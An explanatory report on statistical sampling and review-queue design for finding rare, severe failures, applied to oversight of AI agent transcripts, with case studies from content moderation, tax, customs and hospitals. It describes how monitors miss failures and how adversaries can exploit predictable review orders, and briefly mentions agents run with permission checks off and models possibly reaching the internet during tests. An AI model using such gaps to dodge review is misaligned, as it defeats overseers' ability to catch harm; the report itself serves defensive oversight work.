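Often the reviewers find nothing. Suppose a share *p* of the discarded items are failures and a reviewer recognises a share *r* of the failures they read. Each item then has a chance *rp* of producing a find, and *n* items produce none with probability (1 − *rp*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *rp*).

If a team reads *n* random items and finds no failures, it can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*. For rare failures, *n* is close to 3/(*rp*). The formula assumes that someone double-checks every apparent failure, so false alarms are not counted.

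| Failure rate to rule out | Items to read if *r* = 1 | If *r* = 0.8 | If *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 74 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 | 598 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 3,700 | about 6,000 |
| 0.02% | about 15,000 | about 18,700 | about 30,000 |

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) used this calculation in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* to plan a search for flaws in tests of AI agents. They assumed that people recognise 80% of flaws and AI scanners 50%, so to rule out a 5% flaw rate, people would need to read about 75 transcripts or a scanner would need to check about 120.

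The last row of the table is the failure rate among the low-scoring outputs in the earlier example of 100,000 outputs a week. At 500 readings a week, even perfect reviewers would need 30 weeks to read 15,000. If they found no severe failures, there could still be almost 19 a week. Anthropic's filters discard roughly 95,000 flags a week. At their current rate, staff would need about six weeks to read a random sample of 299. If they found no real failures, the filters could still be discarding up to 950 a week.

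Estimating a rate requires reviewing far more items than ruling out a high rate does. In *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, Liu (2019) explains how YouTube measures violations and says that an estimate within 20% of the truth needs about 100 violations in the sample. If one video in 1,000 contains a violation, that means reviewing almost 100,000 random videos. Halving the error to 10% takes four times as many.

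### Using scores to choose where to sample

A team can cut this cost by using the detector's scores to decide where to read. It takes a stratified sample, like the IRS's random audits, but with groups (strata) based on score. It then multiplies each stratum's failure rate by that stratum's share of all items and adds the results:

estimated failure rate = Σ (*N*ₕ/*N*) × *p*ₕ,

where *N*ₕ is the number of items in stratum *h*, *N* is the total and *p*ₕ is the failure rate in that stratum's sample.

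Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, divides *n* readings between the strata so that the estimate is as precise as possible:

*n*ₕ = *n* × *N*ₕσₕ / Σ *N*ₖσₖ, with σₕ = √(*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)).

The quantity σ measures how much items in a stratum differ. It is largest when half of them are failures, and near zero when almost all or almost none are. A stratum therefore gets more readings if it is large or mixed. In the example of 100,000 outputs, 500 readings divide as follows.

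| Group | Outputs | Failure rate | σ | Outputs × σ | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (high scores) | 600 | 70% | 0.458 | 275 | 47 |
| B (middle scores) | 4,400 | 10% | 0.300 | 1,320 | 225 |
| C (low scores) | 95,000 | 0.02% | 0.014 | 1,343 | 228 |

The true number of failures is 879. The estimate from this sample has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of about 131, compared with 417 for a simple random sample of 500 from all the outputs. The simple random sample would have to be about ten times as large to be as precise.

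A poor detector makes this estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because the detector only decides which stratum an item goes into. The sample within each stratum is random, and people decide which items are failures. If the detector gives a severe failure a very low score, the failure goes into group C, where it has the same chance of selection as every other item there. If the scores were worthless, every stratum would have about the same failure rate, and the estimate would be no more precise than one from simple random sampling.

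Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, tested how much stratified sampling reduces the number of labels needed, using 1.7 million online comments that people had already labelled for toxicity. The best design needed about half as many labels as random sampling, while the worst designs didn't reduce the number.

Neyman's formula depends on the failure rates the team is trying to estimate, so the team first has to guess them from a small pilot sample or past data. If that sample or data contains no failures in the low-scoring stratum, the estimated σ there is zero and the formula assigns the stratum no readings, so the team never finds out that the guess was wrong. Wei and colleagues avoid this by adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary harmless item to each stratum's pilot results.

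Reviewers also have to finish the sample. Liu warns that if they start with the highest-scoring videos, the ones they don't get to will mostly be low-scoring, and leaving those out of the calculation can bias the result. A team that puts its random sample into its ordinary queue could easily make this mistake.

### Reporting recall in the European Union

Wei and colleagues developed their method for the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation but doesn't define accuracy. To show why the definition matters, they built a crude filter from ten keywords. It was right about almost 95% of comments, compared with 94% for removing nothing, but it removed only 33% of the toxic ones.

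They propose that platforms report precision and recall instead. Low precision means a platform is removing lawful speech, and low recall means it is leaving up material it should remove. A platform can easily estimate precision from a sample of removed posts. To estimate recall, it also needs an estimate of the violations still visible, which an elusion test provides. Meta's published prevalence figures don't directly provide this estimate because they count views of violating posts rather than the posts.

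As a trial, the researchers estimated recall, the share of personal attacks that moderators removed, for six Reddit forums in December 2022. They labelled 400 visible comments per forum and assumed that every removed comment was a personal attack. This assumption makes the recall figures too high. Recall ranged from about 10% in a politics forum to 84% in a legal advice forum, whose moderators also remove many off-topic comments.

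Their confidence intervals look much too narrow. For the politics forum, they calculate that estimating visible attacks to within 20% of the truth would take 1,033 labels, yet they report an interval of about 8% either way from 400 labels. Their formula gives about 32% either way, which would put recall between roughly 8% and 14%. The contrast with the legal advice forum would remain after this correction, but smaller differences between forums might not.

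Regulators would also have to decide which violations count. Illegal posts are harder to label than posts that break a platform's own rules, because laws differ between countries and labellers may need legal training. A platform's recall could also be very different depending on whether it is measured over all visible posts or only over posts that users had reported.

### How Pinterest measures what users see

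*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the image-sharing site Pinterest has run daily for over a year. The system estimates the share of views that land on posts violating a particular policy. It gives each post its own chance of selection instead of sorting posts into a few strata, and it works in five steps.

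1. The system lists every post that anyone viewed that day, with its number of views *C* and a risk score *s* from Pinterest's detectors. A post without a score gets a typical one, such as the day's median.
2. It gives each post a weight, *w* = *C*^ν (*s*^γ + ε). The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect selection, and Pinterest sets both to 1.
3. It draws a random sample in which each post's chance of selection on a single draw, *p*, is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.
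4. A language model labels the sampled posts using the written policy, and people check a random subset of the labels.
5. The system divides each sampled post's views by *p*, so that posts with a low chance of selection count for more. With *Y* = 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the estimate is Σ(*CY*/*p*) / Σ(*C*/*p*).

The small number ε is a floor that keeps every viewed post eligible. Without it, a post with a score of zero could never enter the sample, and no reweighting in step 5 could account for that post.

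Suppose 10,000 posts score 0.99 and a million score 0.09. Each post has 1,000 views, and ε is 0.01. A high-scoring post has a weight of 1,000 × (0.99 + 0.01) = 1,000, and a low-scoring one has a weight of 100.

| Score | Posts | Weight of each | Expected draws out of 1,100 | Violations found | How much each draw counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 40 | 1 |
| 0.09 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 2 | 10 |

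A low-scoring post is a tenth as likely to be in the sample, so it counts ten times as much. The estimate is

(40 × 1 + 2 × 10) / (100 × 1 + 1,000 × 10) = 60 / 10,100 ≈ 0.59%.

Without the reweighting, the estimate would be 42/1,100, or 3.8%, more than six times too high. If Pinterest had ignored the scores and sampled by views alone, it would have found only six or seven violations on average in 1,100 draws.

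Pinterest's real gains are similar. In three policy areas, using the scores multiplied the share of violations in the sample by 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4, compared with sampling by views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can typically detect a change of 5% to 6.5% in a policy area's prevalence from one week to the next. The company doesn't disclose the actual prevalence, so outsiders can't check the estimates, but it has published a simulation of the method.

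In that simulation, Dobi and colleagues made the detector's scores progressively worse. The estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, while their intervals became 27% wider and then 63% wider. The theory predicts this pattern for a poor detector.

Relying too heavily on a detector does more damage. Raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by about 46%, but raising it to 4 made the interval 2.9 times as wide as it was at 1. A team that chose the setting whose sample contained the most violations would have picked γ = 4, the worst setting, where violations made up 20% of the sample. The 10,000 labels at that setting gave only about as much precision as 100 equally weighted ones, because a few posts with tiny selection chances dominated each estimate.

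### When one find dominates the estimate

In the Pinterest example, two low-scoring posts account for a third of the estimate. If the sample also contained a violating post with a score of zero, that post would have a weight of 10, which is 100 times that of a high-scoring post, and would raise the estimate from 0.59% to 1.57%.

Severity makes the problem much worse. In the example of 100,000 outputs, group C contains 19 failures with a severity of 1,000 each, or 19,000 units of harm, and the other groups contain 2,620 units. If the team reads 228 outputs from group C each week, it finds no failures there in about 95% of weeks and estimates the group's harm as zero. In the other weeks it usually finds one, which represents 95,000/228, or about 417, failures and 417,000 units of harm. That is about 19 times the true harm from all three groups combined. The estimates are correct on average,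 but none is close to the true value in any given week.

The usual formula for the margin of error hides this. When a stratum's sample contains no failures, the formula gives that stratum a standard error of zero, so the estimate looks most certain in the weeks when the sample has missed every failure. Liu found milder versions of the same error when low-scoring strata contained only a few violations. YouTube uses the stratified Wilson interval, which in effect adds imaginary observations to each stratum so that a sample with no failures still adds uncertainty to the estimate. Although the 228 readings turned up no severe failures, the sample-size formula shows that group C could still contain up to about 1,240.

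Liu also describes a way to limit the weight of any one find. The team draws a fixed share λ of its sample at random, ignoring the scores, and the rest by score. No item can then count more than 1/λ times what it would in an ordinary random sample, so if λ is 0.2, the limit is five times. Pinterest's floor gives much weaker protection if ε is tiny, because an eligible post can still have almost no chance of selection.

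Limiting the weights doesn't help when even an ordinary random sample is too small, as it is for group C. There the team needs better strata. In the earlier example, 2,000 of group C's outputs came from agents with dangerous permissions and contained 15 of its 19 severe failures. If the team read 500 of those, it would find three or four failures on average, each standing for only four. Its estimate for these outputs would typically be off by about seven, which is still imprecise but good enough to show that the problem is real. The team would have to report separately that it knew little about the other 93,000. (Designs meant to catch such failures, as opposed to counting them, are the next section's subject.)

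Pinterest automatically checks whether a few posts account for much of a day's prevalence estimate. If they do, experts review the labels on those posts before anyone accepts that prevalence has risen.

### Correcting for wrong labels

Labelling errors distort an estimate from a random sample, and when failures are rare, even a very low false-positive rate matters. Suppose one post in 1,000 violates a policy, and the labeller catches 90% of violations but also labels 0.1% of harmless posts as violations. In a million posts, it would correctly label 900 violations and mislabel 999 harmless posts. The measured prevalence would be 0.19%, almost twice the true 0.1%, and about half of the posts labelled as violations would be harmless.

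If a team knows the labeller's recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, it can undo the error with the Rogan–Gladen correction, which two researchers published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

Here that is (0.0019 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001), or 0.1%. When reviewers verify every failure they find, *f* is close to zero and the correction is just division by *r*. If the *TensorBound* reviewers had recognised only 80% of the failures they read, the estimate of 45 missed failures would rise to 56, and recall would fall from 85% to about 82%.

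When *f* is almost as large as the measured prevalence, a small error in *f* changes the corrected estimate a lot. If the team in the example assumed that *f* was 0.15% when it was actually 0.1%, its corrected estimate would be 0.04%, less than half the true prevalence. If it assumed 0.05%, the estimate would be 0.16%. Measuring a false-positive rate of 0.1% to within 20% takes almost 100,000 harmless posts with verified labels, as many as the team would need to measure the prevalence.

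Pinterest therefore doesn't apply the correction by default. It tunes its labeller mainly to avoid false positives. It uses the correction when *f* reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the language model's estimate of prevalence differs from the human estimate by nearly as much as the smallest change Pinterest wants to detect. It also estimates *r* and *f* on posts drawn by the same weighted method, because a labeller may make more mistakes on widely viewed or risky posts than on a convenient test set. Changing the labeller can also shift the results. In one policy area, the models Pinterest tested had recall ranging from 14 percentage points below a single human reviewer's to 4 points above it.

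The labeller should also be independent of the detector. Xu, Paek and colleagues (2026) warn in *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* that a team can underestimate prevalence if it skips the labelling and counts every item above the detector's threshold as a failure.

Xu and colleagues, who also work at Pinterest, compare product changes with less labelling. They label a sample once to find the violation rate in each band of scores, then apply those rates to later traffic. In one test, they removed posts that scored above a threshold. They estimated a 26% drop in prevalence using the old rates, but fresh labels showed a 19% drop. (They altered the published figures for confidentiality.) The method also can't detect a new kind of violation that scores low, because it assumes that the low band's violation rate hasn't changed.

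### Checking AI scanners on agent transcripts

Mohl and colleagues applied these methods to AI transcripts in July 2026. They built scanners, language models instructed to look for a particular flaw, and ran them on transcripts of agents taking benchmark tests. For example, one scanner looked for agents that could see the answers, and another looked for broken tools. The researchers aimed to have people read 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark. They then weighted each transcript by how many similar ones it stood for.

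The results for the scanners built on GPT-5.4 show how much the unflagged transcripts matter.

| Flaw | Transcripts people read | Flaws they confirmed | Share flagged, unweighted | Recall after weighting | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent could see the answer | 333 | 62 | 84% | 70% | 58–84% |
| Unclear answer format | 163 | 20 | 70% | 25% | 13–51% |
| Agent could guess the answer | 79 | 19 | 95% | 93% | 80–100% |
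| Broken tools | 167 | 10 | 90% | 74% | 42–100% |

For unclear answer formats, the scanner's estimated recall was only 25%, even though it had flagged 14 of the 20 flaws that people confirmed. The other six came from the much larger pool of unflagged transcripts, so each carried far more weight in the estimate. A team that checked only flagged transcripts would have missed those six.

The intervals are wide because people confirmed so few flaws. Mohl and colleagues wanted about 100 per scanner, which would have estimated recall to within ten percentage points, but they found only 10 to 62 even though they oversampled flagged transcripts. If one transcript in ten has a flaw, finding 100 by random reading takes about 1,000 transcripts. *Active Measurement* (Hamilton, Lai and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get more from each label. The method retrains the model after every batch, uses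 it to choose the next batch, and reweights the results to keep the estimate unbiased.

The *TensorBound* reviewers judged records without knowing what the models had decided, but the people checking the benchmark transcripts could see the scanners' output. Someone who sees that a scanner found nothing may read a long transcript less carefully and miss the same flaw. If that happened, the scanners' true recall is lower than these estimates, and more labels collected the same way would not fix the problem.

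## How can a limited review budget catch rare, severe failures?

A random sample lets a team estimate how many failures its queue misses, but it will seldom catch a rare one. *Tradeoffs in Streaming Binary Classification under Limited Inspection Resources* (2021) shows that when inspectors pick transactions at random, the share of frauds they catch rises linearly with the share of transactions they check. A team that reads 0.5% of its items at random therefore catches about 0.5% of its severe failures.

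Reading only the highest-scoring outputs misses severe failures that score low. To catch more of them, a team needs a signal besides the score, such as what an agent had permission to do, how much money it moved or how long its transcript has waited for review. The team can also vary what it reads, to learn about new kinds of failure and to keep opponents from predicting which items it will skip.

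Few researchers have tested such methods on AI transcripts, so AI teams have mainly advice to go on, and most of the evidence comes from tax, customs, fraud and hospital queues. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide led by AISI staff, recommends oversampling categories that are rare but critical, such as conversations about a mental health crisis. It also suggests reading transcripts in which an agent nearly ran out of steps, finished in suspiciously few, or solved hard tasks while failing easy ones. A team can find all of these without a detector's score, but the guide doesn't test whether reviewing them uncovers more failures.

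### Sort by possible harm

The most direct second signal is how much damage an agent could have done. A team can group outputs by the agent's permissions, how much money it could spend, or whether anyone could undo its actions. Much of this information is in access records, which don't depend on the monitor.

In the earlier example of 100,000 outputs, 2,000 came from agents with dangerous permissions and contained 15 of the 19 severe failures. Suppose the team spends 400 of its 500 readings on a random sample of those 2,000 outputs and the other 100 on the highest-scoring outputs. On average, it will find three severe failures and 70 minor ones, or 3,070 units of harm, compared with 350 units if it reads only the highest-scoring outputs. It also has about a 96% chance of catching at least one severe failure each week.

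Using all 500 readings on the dangerous outputs would find even more, 3,750 units. But the 100 readings from the top of the ranking keep the team informed about common failures, and they still find something if the permission records are wrong.

The gain shrinks quickly if the records are wrong. The table keeps the 400–100 split but varies how many of the 19 severe failures are among the 2,000 outputs the team labelled dangerous.

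| Severe failures among the labelled outputs | Severe failures found, on average | Total harm found | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3 | 3,070 | 96% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 1,670 | 83% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 470 | 36% |
| 0.4 (labels no better than chance) | 0.08 | 150 | 8% |

The split still beats confidence-first triage if the label captures only two of the 19 severe failures. With random labels, it does much worse.

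Labels can also be too broad. If cautious managers label 20,000 outputs as dangerous and these include the same 15 failures, 400 readings will find 0.3 of them on average. The total falls to 370 units, barely more than the 350 from reading the highest scores. The total is also 370 if the team labelled the right 2,000 outputs but the failures are only a tenth as harmful as it assumed.

An agent's official permissions may not match what it can do. For example, they would have been misleading for the agents at Anthropic that ran with permission checks switched off. A team should therefore use records of what its agents accessed, where it has them.

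If the detector has some ability to recognise these failures, reading the 400 highest-scoring of the 2,000 outputs in the dangerous group will find more of them than reading 400 at random. But a team that relied only on the scores could miss the same kinds of failures every week, so it should choose some of the 400 at random.

Amazon's advertising business sorts an ad review queue partly by harm. *Prioritised Moderation for Online Advertising*, by Gampa, Valsangkar and colleagues, describes a rule that gives each advertising policy a severity weight, with harmful content involving children weighted above content about weapons. The rule multiplies this weight by a model's probability that an ad breaks the policy, then assigns the ad to a priority group based on the result.

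The researchers then trained models to choose the priority group. In tests on eight million labelled ads, the best of these models caught 5% more bad ads than Amazon's rule and cut the time reviewers spent on harmless ads by 3.5%. Another model, trained to rank the groups, caught 4.2% more bad ads and cut that time by 5.2%. These results show that a team can improve a harm-based queue, but the researchers report no comparison with ranking by probability alone, so it's unclear how much the severity weights help.

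Amazon's rule also still gives a low priority to a serious violation that its models don't recognise.

### Sample in proportion to money

For harms that come in measurable amounts, financial auditors have a method called monetary-unit sampling. It treats every dollar in a ledger as an item to sample. The auditor picks dollars at equal intervals from a random starting point and checks the invoice each one belongs to. The auditor is therefore ten times as likely to check a $10,000 invoice as a $1,000 one.

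The size of the interval follows from the earlier rule that a sample of about 3/*p* items with no failures rules out a failure rate above *p* with 95% confidence. Suppose the ledger totals *V* dollars and the auditor can tolerate errors of up to *T* dollars. Then *p* is *T*/*V*, the auditor needs to pick about 3*V*/*T* dollars, and the interval between them is

*V* / (3*V*/*T*) = *T*/3.

If the ledger totals $10 million and the auditor can tolerate $60,000 of errors, the interval is $20,000 and the sample is 500 dollars.

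For example, if an auditor samples a short ledger at $20,000 intervals from a random starting point of dollar 7,000, they pick dollars 7,000, 27,000, 47,000, 67,000 and 87,000.

| Invoice | Amount | Running total | Chance of a check | Dollars picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3,000 | $3,000 | 15% | |
| B | $12,000 | $15,000 | 60% | 7,000 |
| C | $1,000 | $16,000 | 5% | |
| D | $45,000 | $61,000 | 100% | 27,000 and 47,000 |
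| E | $500 | $61,500 | 2.5% | |
| F | $9,500 | $71,000 | 47.5% | 67,000 |
| G | $4,000 | $75,000 | 20% | |
| H | $25,000 | $100,000 | 100% | 87,000 |

The auditor checks four of the eight invoices, and those four account for $91,500 of the $100,000. The auditor is certain to check any invoice as large as the interval, because at least one of the picked dollars must fall inside it.

The method's weakness is that it relies on recorded amounts. Suppose someone typed $500 for invoice E when the true amount was $50,000. This is probably the largest error in the ledger, but invoice E has the smallest chance of being checked. An unrecorded invoice would have no chance at all. Auditors therefore use monetary-unit sampling mainly to find overstated amounts. To find understated ones, they start from another source, such as later bank payments, and look for the matching entries in the ledger.

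An AI developer could use the same method for agents that make payments. If agents spend $5 million in a week and the team can read 500 transcripts, the sampling interval is $10,000, and the team will read the transcript behind every payment of at least that size. The team should take the amounts from the payment system, because an agent that misplaces a decimal point may repeat the error in its own report.

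This method can catch a large payment that has been split into small ones, whereas a rule to read every transcript with a payment over $10,000 would miss it. If an agent sends $50,000 as a hundred payments of $500 in separate transcripts, each transcript has a 5% chance of selection. If the payments are scattered through the records, the team has more than a 99% chance of reading at least one of those transcripts, but the reviewer still has to notice that the $500 payment is part of something larger.

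Many serious failures, such as a leaked password, have no amount attached. Transcripts with these failures need a minimum chance of selection, as in Pinterest's sampling, or a separate group that is sampled on its own.

### Reserve some readings for exploration

Sorting by harm only works for dangers that a team already knows how to label. To discover others, the team can spend part of its budget on items that its usual rules would exclude. Researchers call this exploration, as opposed to exploitation, which means reading the most promising items.

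Under the international customs rules in TFA Database's *Measure 7.4*, countries must concentrate their checks on high-risk shipments but may also select some at random. But Kim, Mai and colleagues (2020) point out that when officers inspect shipments an AI system is unsure about, they can miss others that would have brought in extra duties.

Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, measured the cost of exploration in tax audits. Working with the IRS, they used the results of its random audits from 2006 to 2014 to simulate a tax authority that could audit 600 of more than 10,000 returns each year. The authority chose returns at random for the first two years. After that, it chose them using a model, trained on the audits so far, that predicted how much tax each taxpayer had underpaid. Each year it also estimated the average underpayment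 across all returns.

| How the authority chose returns | Tax found | Bias in the estimate | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| 10% at random, the rest by prediction | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| At random, favouring high predictions | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |

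The third method sorts returns into groups by predicted underpayment and draws more often from the higher groups. It then reweights the results, as Pinterest does, to keep the estimate unbiased.

Exploration reduced the tax found by at most about 5%, a difference that could be due to chance, but it didn't help the authority find more tax. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the model made enough errors, and the returns varied enough from year to year, that choosing the highest predictions already produced some accidental exploration. They warn that this may not be enough in a larger population.

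They prefer the third method because government agencies often need unbiased estimates, but a review team may be better off with the simpler 10% rule. The rule's estimates were typically off by about 10%, counting both bias and random variation, compared with 31% for the third method.

Exploration did help catch more fraud in customs, where smugglers change their methods. Using several years of data from three countries, Kim and colleagues found that inspecting a mix of likely frauds and shipments the model was unsure about eventually did better than inspecting only likely frauds. Mai (2021), in *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift*, found that each of four countries needed a different amount of exploration. The proposed system adjusts the share of inspections used for exploration as trade patterns and the model's performance change. A fixed share, such as 10%, may therefore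 not suit a particular team's queue.

Another way to explore is to choose outputs at random but give those with higher scores a greater chance of selection. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated insurers that learn only from the claims they investigate. When an insurer always chose the claims with the highest predicted chance of fraud, its model could fail to learn the true pattern however many claims it investigated. The model appeared to learn correctly when the insurer instead chose claims at random, with each claim's chance of selection proportional to its predicted chance of fraud. The researchers haven't proved that this always works.

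This helps a model learn, but it would rarely catch the severe failures in the example of 100,000 outputs. With well-calibrated scores, the team would use only about 11 of its 500 readings on the 95,000 low-scoring outputs, and would have about a 0.2% chance a week of catching a severe failure there.

Some methods begin to explore only when the top of the ranking stops producing good results. *FunnelAL* (2026) helps people find items of one kind in a large collection. Its automatic version starts with the highest-ranked items and adds exploration when the average precision of the last three batches falls below 70%. This could be a poor trigger for finding severe failures, because a queue with plenty of real but minor failures could keep precision above 70% indefinitely, and the team would never look further down the ranking.

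Reserving a few readings for random sampling has a similar limit. Reading fifty random low-scoring outputs a week would catch about one severe failure every two years. The team can improve on this by reserving readings for agents, tools or customers whose transcripts nobody has read recently.

Finding one failure can also be far more useful than catching that failure alone, because the team then knows what to look for and can search all its transcripts for similar cases. Anthropic did this after it learned that its models might have reached the internet during tests.

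### Vary the order when opponents can learn it

People who misuse a system may work out which kinds of alerts its reviewers read and choose attacks that trigger other kinds. Suppose a security team gets about 100 database alerts and 100 email alerts a day but can read only 100 in total. A successful database attack does 12 units of harm, and a successful email attack does 6. The attacker knows the team's policy but not which alerts it will read first on a given day.

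| The team's policy | Average harm from a database attack | Average harm from an email attack | Harm if the attacker picks the worse one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always read database alerts first | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Always read email alerts first | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Toss a coin each day | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Start with database alerts on a random two days in three | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The last policy is the best because it makes both attacks equally harmful on average, so the attacker gains nothing by knowing the odds. If the two types of attack do *L*₁ and *L*₂ units of harm, the team should start with the first type with probability *L*₁/(*L*₁ + *L*₂). Randomizing with a coin toss is no better here than always starting with database alerts.

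Random ordering leads to more harm than the best fixed order when nobody adapts to the order the team uses. If the two attacks were equally likely whatever the team did, always reading database alerts first would lead to 3 units of harm on average, compared with 4 for the random policy. Random ordering therefore makes sense for deliberate misuse but not for honest mistakes, such as an agent deleting the wrong file.

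Laszka, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2017) extended this idea to many types of alert in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Alert Prioritization*. The best odds are hard to compute, so they developed a faster approximation. They tested it on one hospital's alerts about possible snooping in patient records, such as when an employee opens the record of someone with the same surname. The approximation came close to the best policy, but they didn't test how much better that policy was than a fixed order.

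Yan, Li and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Get Your Workload in Order*, using later records from the same hospital and a set of credit applications. Their policy randomised the order of alert types and capped the review time for each type, so one busy type couldn't take the whole budget. They compared this with a fixed order, in which reviewers started with the most harmful type and read as many of those alerts as possible before moving on. The fixed order did very poorly because the simulated attackers could predict which alerts the reviewers wouldn't reach.

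A team that sorts transcripts by possible harm should keep some chance of reading those from agents with fewer permissions. If people learn that reviewers read only the transcripts of agents with dangerous permissions, they can misuse an agent with fewer permissions instead.

With Yan and colleagues' policy, reading 90 of about 420 hospital alerts a day was enough to deter every simulated attacker. Real attackers would probably be harder to deter. The researchers chose the attackers' rewards and penalties themselves and assumed that attackers were fully rational. They also assumed that each attack took one step, but many real attacks take several, which could give reviewers more chances to catch them.

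In *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019) let attackers and defenders adapt to each other over time. They trained a defender's policy against increasingly well-adapted attackers, using alerts from Suricata, a program that looks for network intrusions. The trained policy did 50% better than dividing the budget evenly among alert types, and the even division did much better than following Suricata's built-in priorities.

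The trained policy also performed well when assumptions about the attacker were wrong. Its results were only 5% worse when the defender misestimated the attacker's resources, and it still beat the alternatives when the attacker followed a simple rule instead of adapting. In a second test, on credit-card fraud, it was typically at least 25% better than the other methods. The network test was artificial, though, because the harmless traffic came from ten desktop computers and the researchers multiplied the alerts from that traffic by 100.

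Training such a policy takes expertise and examples of known attacks. A smaller team could start by dividing its review budget among alert types and choosing alerts at random within each type. This is easy to set up, and Tong and colleagues' results suggest that it can be a large improvement on fixed priorities.

### Limit how long an item can wait

In a ranked queue, a low-ranked item can keep waiting as long as higher-ranked items keep arriving. A maximum waiting time prevents this by moving any item that reaches the limit to the front.

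In *Smart Chest X-ray Worklist Prioritization using Artificial Intelligence*, Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020) simulated a limited review budget with data from a university hospital. The simulation covered about a million X-rays and measured the time until a radiologist finished each report. An AI model checked each X-ray for eight findings and ranked the X-rays by urgency, with collapsed lungs at the top. The model missed 18% of collapsed lungs, and some of those X-rays went to the end of the queue.

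| Order of reading | Collapsed lung: average wait | Collapsed lung: longest wait | Congestion: average wait | Congestion: longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 80 minutes | 890 minutes | 81 minutes | 916 minutes |
| Ranked by AI | 36 minutes | 1,178 minutes | 45 minutes | 2,018 minutes |
| Ranked by AI, with a waiting limit | 39 minutes | 979 minutes | 48 minutes | 1,357 minutes |
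| Ranked by a perfect detector | 30 minutes | 320 minutes | 35 minutes | 510 minutes |

Ranking by AI cut the average wait for patients with a collapsed lung by more than half, but raised the longest wait from about 15 hours to almost 20. A limit on waiting time brought the longest wait down to about 16 hours and added only three minutes to the average. Even with the limit, the longest wait for patients with congestion was almost 50% longer than with no ranking. The limit therefore reduced the danger to patients whose condition the AI missed, but did not remove it.

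The limit was still needed with a more sensitive detector. When the researchers adjusted the AI to miss only 5% of collapsed lungs, the longest wait rose to 1,293 minutes. The adjustment also raised false alarms from 5% to 20% of X-rays without a collapsed lung, so the few patients the AI still missed probably had more X-rays ahead of them in the queue.

*A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) examines hospitals that use several AI tools in one queue. In one example, a clinic puts suspected blockages of a major brain artery ahead of suspected brain bleeds. The framework compares waiting times with and without AI for each condition, so a clinic can predict which patients will wait longer. A review team could make the same comparison for each kind of failure.

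Waiting limits are harder to use for AI transcripts than for X-rays, because hospitals eventually read every X-ray, while AI developers read only a tiny share of their transcripts. If unread outputs moved to the front of the queue after seven days, about 99,500 of the example's 100,000 weekly outputs would reach the limit each week. The team could read only 500 of them, and the ranking would no longer determine which ones it read.

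A review deadline can work for a group small enough to read in full. Suppose agents permanently delete live data in 60 of the week's outputs. The team could promise to read all 60 within two days and still have 440 readings for everything else. It can't promise this for all 2,000 outputs from agents with dangerous permissions, but with 400 readings it can give each of them a one-in-five chance of review.

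## Will a reviewer recognise a rare failure when it arrives?

Most of the calculations so far assume that a reviewer who opens a failed transcript recognises the failure. If reviewers recognised only half of the failures they opened, a team that reads 400 of the 2,000 outputs from agents with dangerous permissions would catch 1.5 severe failures a week instead of three. Its chance of catching at least one would fall from 96% to 79%. Experiments on people searching for rare things suggest that reviewers could easily miss half.

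### People miss more when targets are rare

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search for targets in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Researchers have since found it in searches for skin lesions, road hazards and cancers in mammograms, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

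One reason people miss rare targets is that they answer too quickly. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among up to 18 everyday objects. Half of the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Pictures with a tool | Missed, with no chance to correct | Missed, before corrections | Missed, after corrections |
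|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

Many of the people who missed a rare tool had seen it, but had already answered "absent" out of habit. A review team can make such slips easy to fix by letting reviewers reopen transcripts they have just dismissed. This would probably help less than it did in the experiment, where people answered within about three seconds, because a transcript takes minutes to read. For the same reason, Fleck and Mitroff doubted that haste explains the cancers radiologists miss.

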